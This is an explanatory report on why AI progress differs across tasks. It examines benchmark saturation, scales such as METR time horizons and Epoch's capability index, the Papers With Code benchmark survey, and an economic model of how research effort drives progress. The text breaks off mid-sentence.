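# Whether research intensity and benchmark saturation explain why AI improves faster at some tasks than others

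## What does it mean for AI to improve faster at one task than at another?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) task by task. A task is a kind of work for an AI system, such as naming the object in a photograph, translating a sentence, playing Go or repairing a computer program. To compare systems on a task, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One task may have many benchmarks. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best score reported on a benchmark by a given date, and most charts of AI progress plot it against time.

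Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Training adjusts a network's many internal weights until its outputs fit the training examples. Deep learning has dominated most areas of AI since the 2010s. For much of that time researchers built a separate system for each task, but they now apply one general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to most of them.

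AI performance records have risen at very different speeds across tasks. Programs that classify photographs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years, while Go programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to world champion. There are four possible explanations. The first is research intensity, the amount of research effort a task receives. When more people try more ideas, the task improves faster. The second is saturation, which occurs when the best systems already score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it can't measure further progress. The third is compute, since developers may have used more of it on some tasks, or the same amount may have produced larger gains. The fourth is onset year, the year in which deep learning first beat other methods on a task. Tasks that deep learning reached early may have already had their quick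 gains, while tasks it reached later are still improving quickly.

All four presuppose that someone can say which of two tasks improved faster, and this is harder than it looks.

### Why a score stops rising

A benchmark's record is the best score anyone has reported on it, so it can only rise or stay the same. It may stay the same for three reasons. Methods may have stalled, so that researchers keep trying but can't beat the record. Researchers may have moved to a newer benchmark and stopped reporting results on the old one, even if current systems would score higher on it. Or scores may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, which is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong or ambiguous. The third case is usually called saturation, and the first two stagnation.

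Explaining the pace of progress requires knowing why AI appears to have stopped improving at a task. If methods have stalled, the slowdown is real. If researchers have moved on to other tasks, AI might still have improved with more work. If the benchmark is saturated, it can no longer measure improvement, and researchers need a harder one.

Benchmark scores alone can't show why progress has slowed. On MNIST, where the task is to identify handwritten digits, the best error rate fell from about 0.7% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took roughly ten more to reach 0.23%, a difference of 17 digits on the 10,000-image test. The methods may have reached their limit, most researchers may have moved on to photographs, or the remaining digits may have been too badly written for any reader to be sure of them. The curve is compatible with any of these explanations. Even a survey of 3,765 benchmarks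 can only count plateaus from the scores. Determining their causes requires other evidence, such as how many groups still submit results and whether the remaining errors are real.

### Points, errors and odds

When scores on both tasks are rising, their rates of improvement are hard to compare for a different reason. Suppose that over the same few years the best system on task A goes from 50% to 75% correct, while the best system on task B goes from 90% to 96%. Which task improved faster?

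| Measure | Task A | Task B | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 25 | 6 | A |
| Factor by which errors fell | 2 (from 50% to 25%) | 2.5 (from 10% to 4%) | B |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.10 | 0.98 | A, slightly |

The odds in the last row are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On task A they rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a factor of 3, whose natural logarithm is 1.10. On task B they rise from 9:1 to 24:1, a factor of 2.67, whose logarithm is 0.98.

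Percentage points are useful to a manager who wants to know how many more jobs in a hundred are done right. Someone who has to fix every mistake cares more about the error factor, since the number of mistakes to fix on task B has fallen from ten to four. Log-odds come from the theory of educational testing, which usually assumes that each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same amount. They matter here because the two most ambitious scales of AI progress, described below, are based on them.

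Some comparisons come out the same on every measure that rises with the score. If task C goes from 40% to 80% while task D goes from 50% to 75%, C has improved more on any such measure, because its range contains all of D's. The ranges for tasks A and B don't overlap, since B starts well above where A finishes, so which improved more depends on how the measure weights gains at low scores relative to gains at high scores.

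Even this assumes that percentages on different benchmarks are comparable, but they depend on which problems each benchmark includes. Suppose we remove 80 easy problems, which both the old and the new system solve, from task B's 100-problem benchmark. Of the remaining 20, the old system solves 10 and the new one solves 16, so task B now goes from 50% to 80%. It shows more improvement than task A in percentage points, error factor and log-odds, even though neither system's answers have changed. Of these three measures, only the error factor stays the same (at 2.5), and adding problems that no system can solve would change it too.

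Whether progress on ImageNet sped up or slowed down depends on how it is measured. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, used in an annual contest that began in 2010. Under the usual scoring, a system may make five guesses per picture. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012, and reports 4.5% for a system from 2015. Accuracy therefore rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2012 and 3.6 points a year from 2012 to 2015, which suggests that progress slowed by nearly half. But the factor by which errors fell each year increased from 1.36 in the first period to 1.50 in the second, so progress sped up by that measure.

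In 2017, a writer on AI trends charted raw accuracy and concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing down. The writer then added a correction attributing the apparent slowdown to the measure, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% and its gains must shrink near that limit regardless of how the systems are improving. The ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 rose in a roughly straight line when replotted as the negative logarithm of the error rate, apart from a jump in 2012, when deep learning arrived.

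### Years taken to cross the human range

Progress on different tasks can be compared by measuring AI against human skill instead of by score. The AI Impacts histories use a low and a high level of human skill on a task and count the years between AI reaching the first and reaching the second.

For ImageNet, the low level came from five people who tried the task on a website and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The high level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories. AI passed the low level in 2012 and the high level in 2015.

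Games took far longer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives at least 30 years for Go, from its best estimate that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 to AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player in 2017. Draughts took at least 33 years, ending with the program Chinook in 1994, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020). Chess took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020). For the video game StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about two decades from beginner to high professional level, a slightly lower endpoint than in the other games.

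Several of these dates are uncertain. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so few had ratings. The draughts history relies mostly on Wikipedia, and its compilers found enough discrepancies there to call the data somewhat unreliable. The starting date for StarCraft comes from private conversations with people who write competing programs. The finishing date is also debatable. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players in December 2018, but Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, describes the resulting complaint that the program could control the game faster and more precisely than any person, so it was arguably playing a different game.

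An error of a few years would not eliminate the gap between three years and thirty. A larger problem is that the human range may be much wider for some tasks than for others. In chess it runs from a novice to the strongest player in history, whereas few people practise ImageNet, and the range there runs from a handful of volunteers to one diligent annotator.

Chess ratings allow a rough check. In the Elo system, every 400-point difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. The chess programs in AI Impacts' history climbed from about 800 points to 2,902 over 49 years, which multiplies the odds by about 180,000, or by 1.28 a year. On ImageNet, the odds of a correct label rose from 5.5:1 in 2012 to 21:1 in 2015, or by 1.57 a year. ImageNet took about a sixteenth as many years as chess, but its odds grew only about twice as fast. Beating an opponent and labelling a picture correctly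 are different things, so comparing the growth of their odds is no more authoritative than comparing years. But most of the apparent gap between the two tasks could come from how much people's abilities vary at each, rather than from how fast machines improved.

A scale based on the range of human performance also can't measure AI's gains beyond the best humans. For example, the best chess program of July 2020 was rated 3,558, more than 650 points above the first program to surpass every human player.

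### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the AI itself often takes much less.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from 170 tasks in software and machine learning. The easiest take a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). A harder one, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom graphics-chip code, takes eight hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. Researchers' own estimates filled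 the gaps. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted this equation:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is S-shaped and turns any number into a probability. At zero it gives 50%, so a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks as long as its horizon.

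Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to the system's log-odds of success on every task in the set.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, horizons doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that recent models finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

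This measure is attractive for comparing tasks because it applies the same unit, human time, to both programming and mathematics, and it has no fixed ceiling as long as someone can supply longer tasks. It assumes that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. This holds fairly well on METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. On other tasks the link can be much weaker, and time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

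Equal multiples of the time horizon can also represent unequal progress within software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve, where METR had used a straight line. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Given such differences within one set of software tasks, there is little reason to expect a tenfold increase in software to represent the same progress as one in, say, translation.

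The measurement also depends on whose time is counted. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained a piece of software to fix the same problems. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By then, few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the best systems. In a later note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of some older ones.

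Measurement errors affect METR's estimates of time horizons more than its estimate of how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. This is encouraging because comparing how fast AI improves at different tasks depends on growth rates. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

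### One axis for models and benchmarks

Time horizons need people with stopwatches. The research group Epoch AI found a way to do without them, by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken several. If many models score about 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is evidently harder, and a model known only from the second can still take its place beside a model known only from the first. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into one equation:

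score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50% when the two are equal. The slope α is large for a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability can then take a model from solving few of them to solving most. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because these would add too little to the links.

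The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, because predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we halve every C and D and double every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set both by assigning WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

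Epoch AI now publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 41 benchmarks. It uses different units, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defines by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Ho and colleagues make the strong assumption that one number can describe a model. They grant that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. A single number predicts scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, where it accounts for about 81% of the variation on average.

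The assumption is a problem, though, for explaining why AI improves faster at some tasks than others. Suppose that replacing an old model with a new one raises the score on task A from 50% to 75% and on task B from 90% to 96%. In Epoch's equation, the new model has a single gain in capability, which applies to both tasks. The equation can fit the different rises only by giving A's benchmark a slightly steeper slope than B's, which makes the difference in pace a property of the benchmarks. So the scale can show how fast AI as a whole is improving, but faster improvement at A than at B can appear only in the equation's errors.

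Those errors have a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies train for different things. The single axis fits people even less well. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ordering of difficulty can reproduce both results. Epoch AI also computes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which capture some of the differences between tasks that the single axis leaves out.

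### The missing unit

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all these scales. He argues that measuring how fast AI improves requires a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming, and that no existing measure of AI meets this requirement. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but very poor evidence of how much better. Similarly, marks of 6 and 4 out of 10 don't show that one pupil is 50% better at mathematics than the other.

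Games come closest to an exception, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess, and Elo ratings measure winning. But Elo points for chess can't be converted into points for translation.

Lewis points out that the logistic curve in Epoch's index determines how gains at low scores compare with gains at high ones. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 75% counts as much as a rise from 90% to 96.4%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would weight these gains differently. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

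The choice of scale determines whether progress looks steady or exponential. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number, C, predicts METR's time horizons well through the formula horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). If C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, the horizon therefore grows more than sevenfold every year. Lewis calls the two charts essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and adds that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined.

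Lewis also argues that benchmarks evolve along with the models. Test writers choose problems that current systems fail and the next ones might solve, so the measured pace of AI progress depends partly on their choices. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale nearly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, and they saw a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons as reassuring. Lewis thinks the two measures may agree because they share a flaw.

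This matters less for the broad history of AI as a whole than it might seem. Lewis concedes that replacing the logistic curve with another would change the details of Epoch's chart but leave its overall shape much the same. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the abilities of AI systems without assuming a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, their result, once rescaled, almost coincided with METR's original trend.

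Comparisons between tasks are more vulnerable to distortion by the measure than comparisons of one task over time. The distortion in a single task's chart is unknown, but it stays the same from year to year as long as the benchmark does. When two tasks are compared, each may be distorted differently. If a study reports that tasks with more researchers improve faster, it has shown this only for the measure it used, whether points, errors or years, and the first thing to check is whether the result holds under a different measure.

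## What do the records of thousands of benchmarks show?

The widest survey of AI progress across tasks is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). It draws on Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and kept a table of reported scores for each benchmark. The survey covers 3,765 benchmarks and 947 tasks in computer vision (images and video) and natural language processing (text), with record scores from 2008 to mid-2021.

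The scores needed a good deal of cleaning because some benchmarks report accuracy, which should go up, and others report an error rate, which should go down. Ott and colleagues inverted the error rates so that every curve rises as systems improve. The right direction was clear for 662 types of score. Another 87 appeared as higher-is-better on some benchmarks and lower-is-better on others, so the team resolved these by hand.

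Many of the benchmarks have very little history:

| | Language | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 1,318 | 2,447 | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 661 (50%) | 1,274 (52%) | 1,935 (51%) |
| Tasks with at least one result | 346 | 601 | 947 |
| Tasks with results at three or more dates | 197 (57%) | 386 (64%) | 583 (62%) |

A benchmark with results at only one or two dates has too few points to trace a curve, so any study of pace has to exclude nearly half the benchmarks and more than a third of the tasks. The excluded tasks are probably the ones that few people worked on. Losing them makes it harder to test whether research intensity matters, since the test has to compare neglected tasks with heavily researched ones.

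### Three shapes of curve

To see what shapes the curves take, Ott and colleagues kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about one in six of all the benchmarks. There are more curves than benchmarks because a benchmark that reports several types of score has a curve for each. They kept each curve flat at the record score until a new result beat it, rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1, and adjusted all the curves to the same length. They then sorted the curves into three groups with a self-organising map, a simple neural network that puts similar items close together.

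The largest group, with 460 curves (43%), climbs steadily, as ImageNet does. Another 378 curves (35%) come close to their highest score very early and gain little afterwards. One example is UCF101, a benchmark on recognising human actions in video clips. The remaining 241 (22%) stay almost flat for a long time and then jump, as in PROTEINS, a benchmark on predicting what a protein does.

Rescaling the curves makes their shapes comparable but discards most of the information about pace. After rescaling, a rise from 20% to 30% ends at the same height as a rise from 20% to 99%, and a curve covering eighteen months is as long as one covering ten years. "Early" levelling-off therefore means early in that benchmark's own history, and the "highest" score is the best reported, which may be far below the best possible.

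Ott and colleagues name stalled methods, lost interest and saturation as possible causes of the 378 plateaus, but don't try to separate these causes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text-only benchmarks, notes that the earlier survey describes saturation without giving a numerical criterion.

The three groups would be more relevant to differences between tasks if some tasks mostly had steady curves and others mostly had late bursts. Ott and colleagues published each benchmark's group as supplementary data, but they didn't break the groups down by task.

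### Measuring when the gains came

The survey's other main product is a pair of maps, one for language and one for vision, which plot gains by task and date. The maps needed a common unit, and raw scores wouldn't do. If a benchmark has two equally common answers, a program that guesses gets 50%, so a score of 60% is poor there but might be excellent on a benchmark with a thousand categories. Ceilings vary too. Ott and colleagues say the best solution would be to set a floor for each benchmark with a trivially simple program and a ceiling with human experts, but very few benchmarks have such data. They used each benchmark's own first and last records instead:

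r = (new best − previous best) / (last best − first best)

They call r the relative improvement. It is the share of a benchmark's whole recorded gain that came in a single step. Here are two invented benchmarks, each with a first result and three later records:

| | First result | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on benchmark E | 50% | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| r on benchmark E | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
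| Best score on benchmark F | 90% | 90.5% | 91.25% | 91.5% |
| r on benchmark F | – | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

On benchmark E, the total gain is 30 points. The step from 60% to 75% is 15 points, half of the total, so r is 0.50.

The values of r on a benchmark always add up to 1. On benchmark E, the three steps add up to (60 − 50) + (75 − 60) + (80 − 75). The 60s and 75s cancel, which leaves 80 − 50, the same number the formula divides by. This happens on every benchmark, whatever its total gain. Benchmark E gained twenty times as many points as benchmark F, yet the two would look identical on the maps. The maps can show when the gains on a task came, but they can't be used to rank tasks by how much they gained.

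The formula also makes progress on a benchmark look slower the more often researchers break its record. If they broke the record ten times after the first result, the average r is 0.1, and if they broke it only twice, the average is 0.5. This biases the maps against showing a link between research effort and large gains. There is also a bias in the other direction, because when several results on one task fall in the same month, the maps show only the largest r. A task with many benchmarks therefore has more chances to show a large gain.

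The values can also change as new results come in. If a new system took benchmark E to 95%, the whole gain would become 45 points, and the r of the step from 60% to 75% would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. The same gain could therefore appear more important on a map drawn in 2022 than on one drawn in 2026.

### What happened on which tasks

According to Ott and colleagues, image classification was the first computer vision task to see intense research and continuous progress, from 2013, soon after deep learning began to excel at it. Notable advances followed in 3D vision from 2016, in image generation from 2017, and in 2018–2019 in few-shot learning, where a system must learn a new category from a handful of examples.

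Researchers started early on image classification and semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image by what it belongs to), but they were still setting records in both well into 2021. In image classification they also kept creating new benchmarks, especially few-shot ones, so some of the later work was on harder versions of the task.

In language, records first became frequent in 2014–2016, on information extraction, sentiment analysis, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and question answering. Relative improvements stayed modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly in 2018–2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language systems may have become much more capable in those years, while benchmark scores still had room to rise. This timing fits the release in October 2018 of BERT, a Google language model that improved results on many language tasks at once.

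But a wave of new benchmarks could also have produced the cluster. Researchers created language benchmarks at a fast-growing rate between 2015 and 2018 and added many more, for a wide variety of tasks, in 2018 and 2019. A young benchmark with two or three records has large values of r however small its gains in points, so a wave of them would produce many large values even if language systems were improving at a constant rate. Both things may have happened. Restricting the map to benchmarks that already existed in 2015, or going back to the raw scores, would help to separate them.

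Ott and colleagues also gave every benchmark a status for each year: new, setting records, quiet or abandoned. From 2019, many language benchmarks had no new record or no results at all, and these benchmarks weren't concentrated in any particular type of task. But no language task stopped producing records altogether once work on it was established.

This is some evidence against the idea that AI had reached a hard limit on certain language tasks. If it had, the quiet benchmarks should have been concentrated in those tasks. Instead, benchmarks went quiet across all the tasks while the tasks themselves stayed active, which looks more like researchers moving from old benchmarks to new ones. The evidence is weaker because Ott and colleagues put benchmarks that people tried and failed to beat in the same class as those that nobody tried that year.

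### Judging by eye

Ott and colleagues conclude that gains on the vision map follow many different patterns that "elude simple narratives about benchmark intensity and progress". Across both fields, they say that gains on specific tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern and that progress remains rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts.

This is weak evidence that research intensity doesn't explain why some tasks improve faster. Because r adds up to 1 on every benchmark, even a perfect correlation between the effort spent on a task and its total gain would not appear on the map.

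The map could in principle show whether a task's gains come in its busiest years. But Ott and colleagues looked for patterns by eye and ran no regression, and moderate correlations are hard to see by eye. Suppose the correlation between activity on a task and the size of its gains in the same period were 0.3. Activity would then account for 9% of the variation in gains, and a map with hundreds of rows would look like a jumble. A regression with one data point for each of the 386 vision tasks that have results at three or more dates would still detect the link easily, since the estimate would be about six times its standard error. Their verdict fairly describes the map and is evidence against a very regular relationship in timing, but it is little evidence against a loose one.

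Ott and colleagues used the survey's statistical tests to study a different question, which was why some datasets attract more work than others. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% were used in as many papers as all the rest. The survey compared 20 heavily used datasets from that year, with a median of 14 papers each, with 20 little-used ones, with a median of 2. Of the heavily used datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the little-used ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with 20%. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference.

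These comparisons explain which benchmarks attracted attention, but they don't show what that attention achieved. They suggest that researchers choose benchmarks partly for convenience and prestige. This matters for any later test because, if researchers simply chose benchmarks where results were already improving, a correlation between effort and progress would show very little about whether effort causes progress.

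Ott and colleagues suggest that one reason the patterns are so irregular is that deep learning methods developed for one task can be applied to others. During the burst of progress in vision, researchers applied convolutional networks, which had worked well on images, to text classification. Later they applied the transformer, a network design from language research, to images. A task can therefore improve quickly with few researchers of its own, and counting the papers on that task will miss the work on other tasks that contributed to its progress.

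### What the records leave out

Papers With Code relied on people to enter results, and most results were never entered. To estimate how many were missing, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers, chosen at random, and only 14 (3.8%) reported a result that was a record at the time. That rate implies about 291 such papers in the whole collection. Papers With Code had records from 95, or about a third.

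That third is a rough estimate because the sample has only 14 record-setting papers. The usual margin of error puts the true share anywhere from about a fifth to a little over half.

The authors consider a third enough for aggregate analysis. They cite an earlier study by Koch and colleagues, which found that the website was somewhat biased towards recent work but that most of the papers it left out had little impact. Missing records could still distort the shapes of individual curves. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by five points a year, from 60% to 80% over four years, but the website has only the first and last results. The curve would stay flat for four years and then jump by 20 points. Some of the 241 curves that show stagnation followed by a burst may therefore come from benchmarks where scores rose steadily.

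Scores on the same benchmark are also not always comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the language model LLaMA 65B has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, because the test was run with different software. That 15-point gap is larger than many gains between consecutive records, so a table that mixes results from different software can show progress where there was none.

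The analysis also gives little weight to results below the record. Counting them by task and year would help to show whether progress slowed because methods stalled or because researchers lost interest. Ott and colleagues did count, for each field as a whole, how many benchmarks had any new results and how many had new records, but they didn't use the difference between the two counts to explain why particular tasks slowed down. The number of benchmarks with any new results peaked in 2020, at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision.

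The record scores end in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, although the team downloaded the data in July 2022. The paper therefore describes the years before general-purpose models took over most tasks, and its patterns may no longer hold. Ott and colleagues also say they meant their analyses mainly to show how researchers use benchmarks, rather than how much AI capability has improved.

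### The end of Papers With Code

Nobody can simply update the survey, because the website behind it, Papers With Code, closed in mid-2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) recount in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that the site began in 2018 and joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". They say that some of its contents are not fully recoverable, including old benchmark tables and links that outsiders had contributed.

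Much of the historical record has survived. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, keeps the *paperswithcode Archive*, which includes the evaluation tables, about 576,000 paper abstracts and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Ott and colleagues also published their cleaned data and programs. Someone could therefore rerun the analysis with a better measure than r, or extend it by several years.

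Extending the Papers With Code record to the present is harder. Hugging Face announced that it would continue the work on its own platform, but López-Moreno and colleagues note that it accepts results only for models that are publicly available there and compatible with its testing software, whereas Papers With Code took results from anywhere. A record limited in this way would leave out closed models, including the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

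In May 2026 Niels Rogge, a Hugging Face employee, launched a separate revival of the old website at a new address. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), he reported about 3,000 evaluation results after the first week and said he was gradually adding more, starting with the models in one of the company's software libraries. The new site also accepts papers and blog posts from elsewhere. It is still far too new to show long-term trends.

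No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the exercise across hundreds of tasks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) covers only reasoning tests. It found 27 benchmarks on which at least one family of models had passed 80% accuracy, and another 25, nearly all recent, on which none had. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) tracks the growing number of language-model benchmarks from 2016 to 2025, but not the scores on them.

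The best source of data for a new survey may be the shared database that Batzner and colleagues built. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. It records who ran each test and, where known, the settings used, and it keeps conflicting scores side by side. This would deal with the MMLU problem, at least for results with recorded settings. Nobody has yet used the database to compare the pace of progress across tasks.

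Researchers could also extract the results that volunteers missed from the published papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) builds a leaderboard from extracted results for one field, graph learning, in which systems learn from networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Doing the same for hundreds of tasks would be a much larger job, but it could raise coverage well above a third.

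More complete records might not be more reliable. Ritzert found that many papers compare their new method with outdated results, and earlier work in the field found that researchers often tune older methods badly. PROTEINS, the survey's example of a long plateau followed by a burst, is a graph-learning benchmark. If the early methods on such a benchmark were poorly tuned, part of a later burst may be progress that better tuning would have produced years earlier.

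## Do tasks improve faster when more researchers work on them?

The survey of 3,765 benchmarks left open whether tasks improve faster when more researchers work on them, because its measure of improvement couldn't capture a task's total gains and it relied on spotting patterns by eye. A sharper test needs a prediction of how much faster a task should improve with more researchers. Economists who study innovation have a standard model for predicting this, and several researchers have applied it to AI.

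More researchers could speed up progress on a task because many new ideas in machine learning fail, and a larger group can try more ideas in a year and find more that work. Public benchmarks add competition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes competitive leaderboard climbing as the main way machine learning advances.

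METR (2026) made a rough estimate of how much work progress takes on one task, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, all using the same eight graphics chips. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about 1,100 hours, or roughly seven months of full-time work for one person. The effort behind each successful contribution also seems to have stayed fairly stable since January 2025. This surprised METR, which expected the work to get harder as the easiest improvements were used up.

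If that is right, effort produced progress at a nearly constant rate. But the evidence is thin. It consists of two interviews and a language model's guesses about the effort behind each contribution, which METR calls very speculative. Better AI tools may also have saved contributors time, masking an increase in difficulty. According to an earlier note by METR (2026), AI agents had produced four recent contributions by April 2026.

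### A model of research and progress

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the productivity of an economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is performance and dA/dt is how fast it rises, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of performance, where 0.10 means 10% a year. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ sets the overall pace for the task.

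The exponent λ determines how much extra research input speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress about 1.41 times as fast, and if λ is 0, it makes no difference. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, an effect called "stepping on toes".

The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as performance, A, rises. With the same number of researchers, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0, progress never gets harder, and if it is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

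A has to be something that can keep growing, so it can't be the percentage of right answers on a benchmark, which can't exceed 100%. Erdil and colleagues use efficiency, which doubles when a new program needs half as much compute to perform as well as an old one.

Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, and that task H has ten times as many researchers as task G. Both tasks start with a performance of 1, and neither gains or loses researchers:

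| | Start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth on task G | 10% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Yearly growth on task H | 32% | 12% | 5.5% |
| H's growth divided by G's | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Performance on task G | 1 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Performance on task H | 1 | 6.7 | 33 |

Task H starts with 3.2 times the growth rate of task G, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2. But its researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, so its growth also slows sooner. After 30 years, H's growth rate is only 1.4 times G's. Eventually the two growth rates become almost equal, with performance on H about ten times higher.

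Growth slows on both tasks because the number of researchers is fixed. To keep it constant, research input has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which means that A^(−β) × I^λ must not change. That happens when

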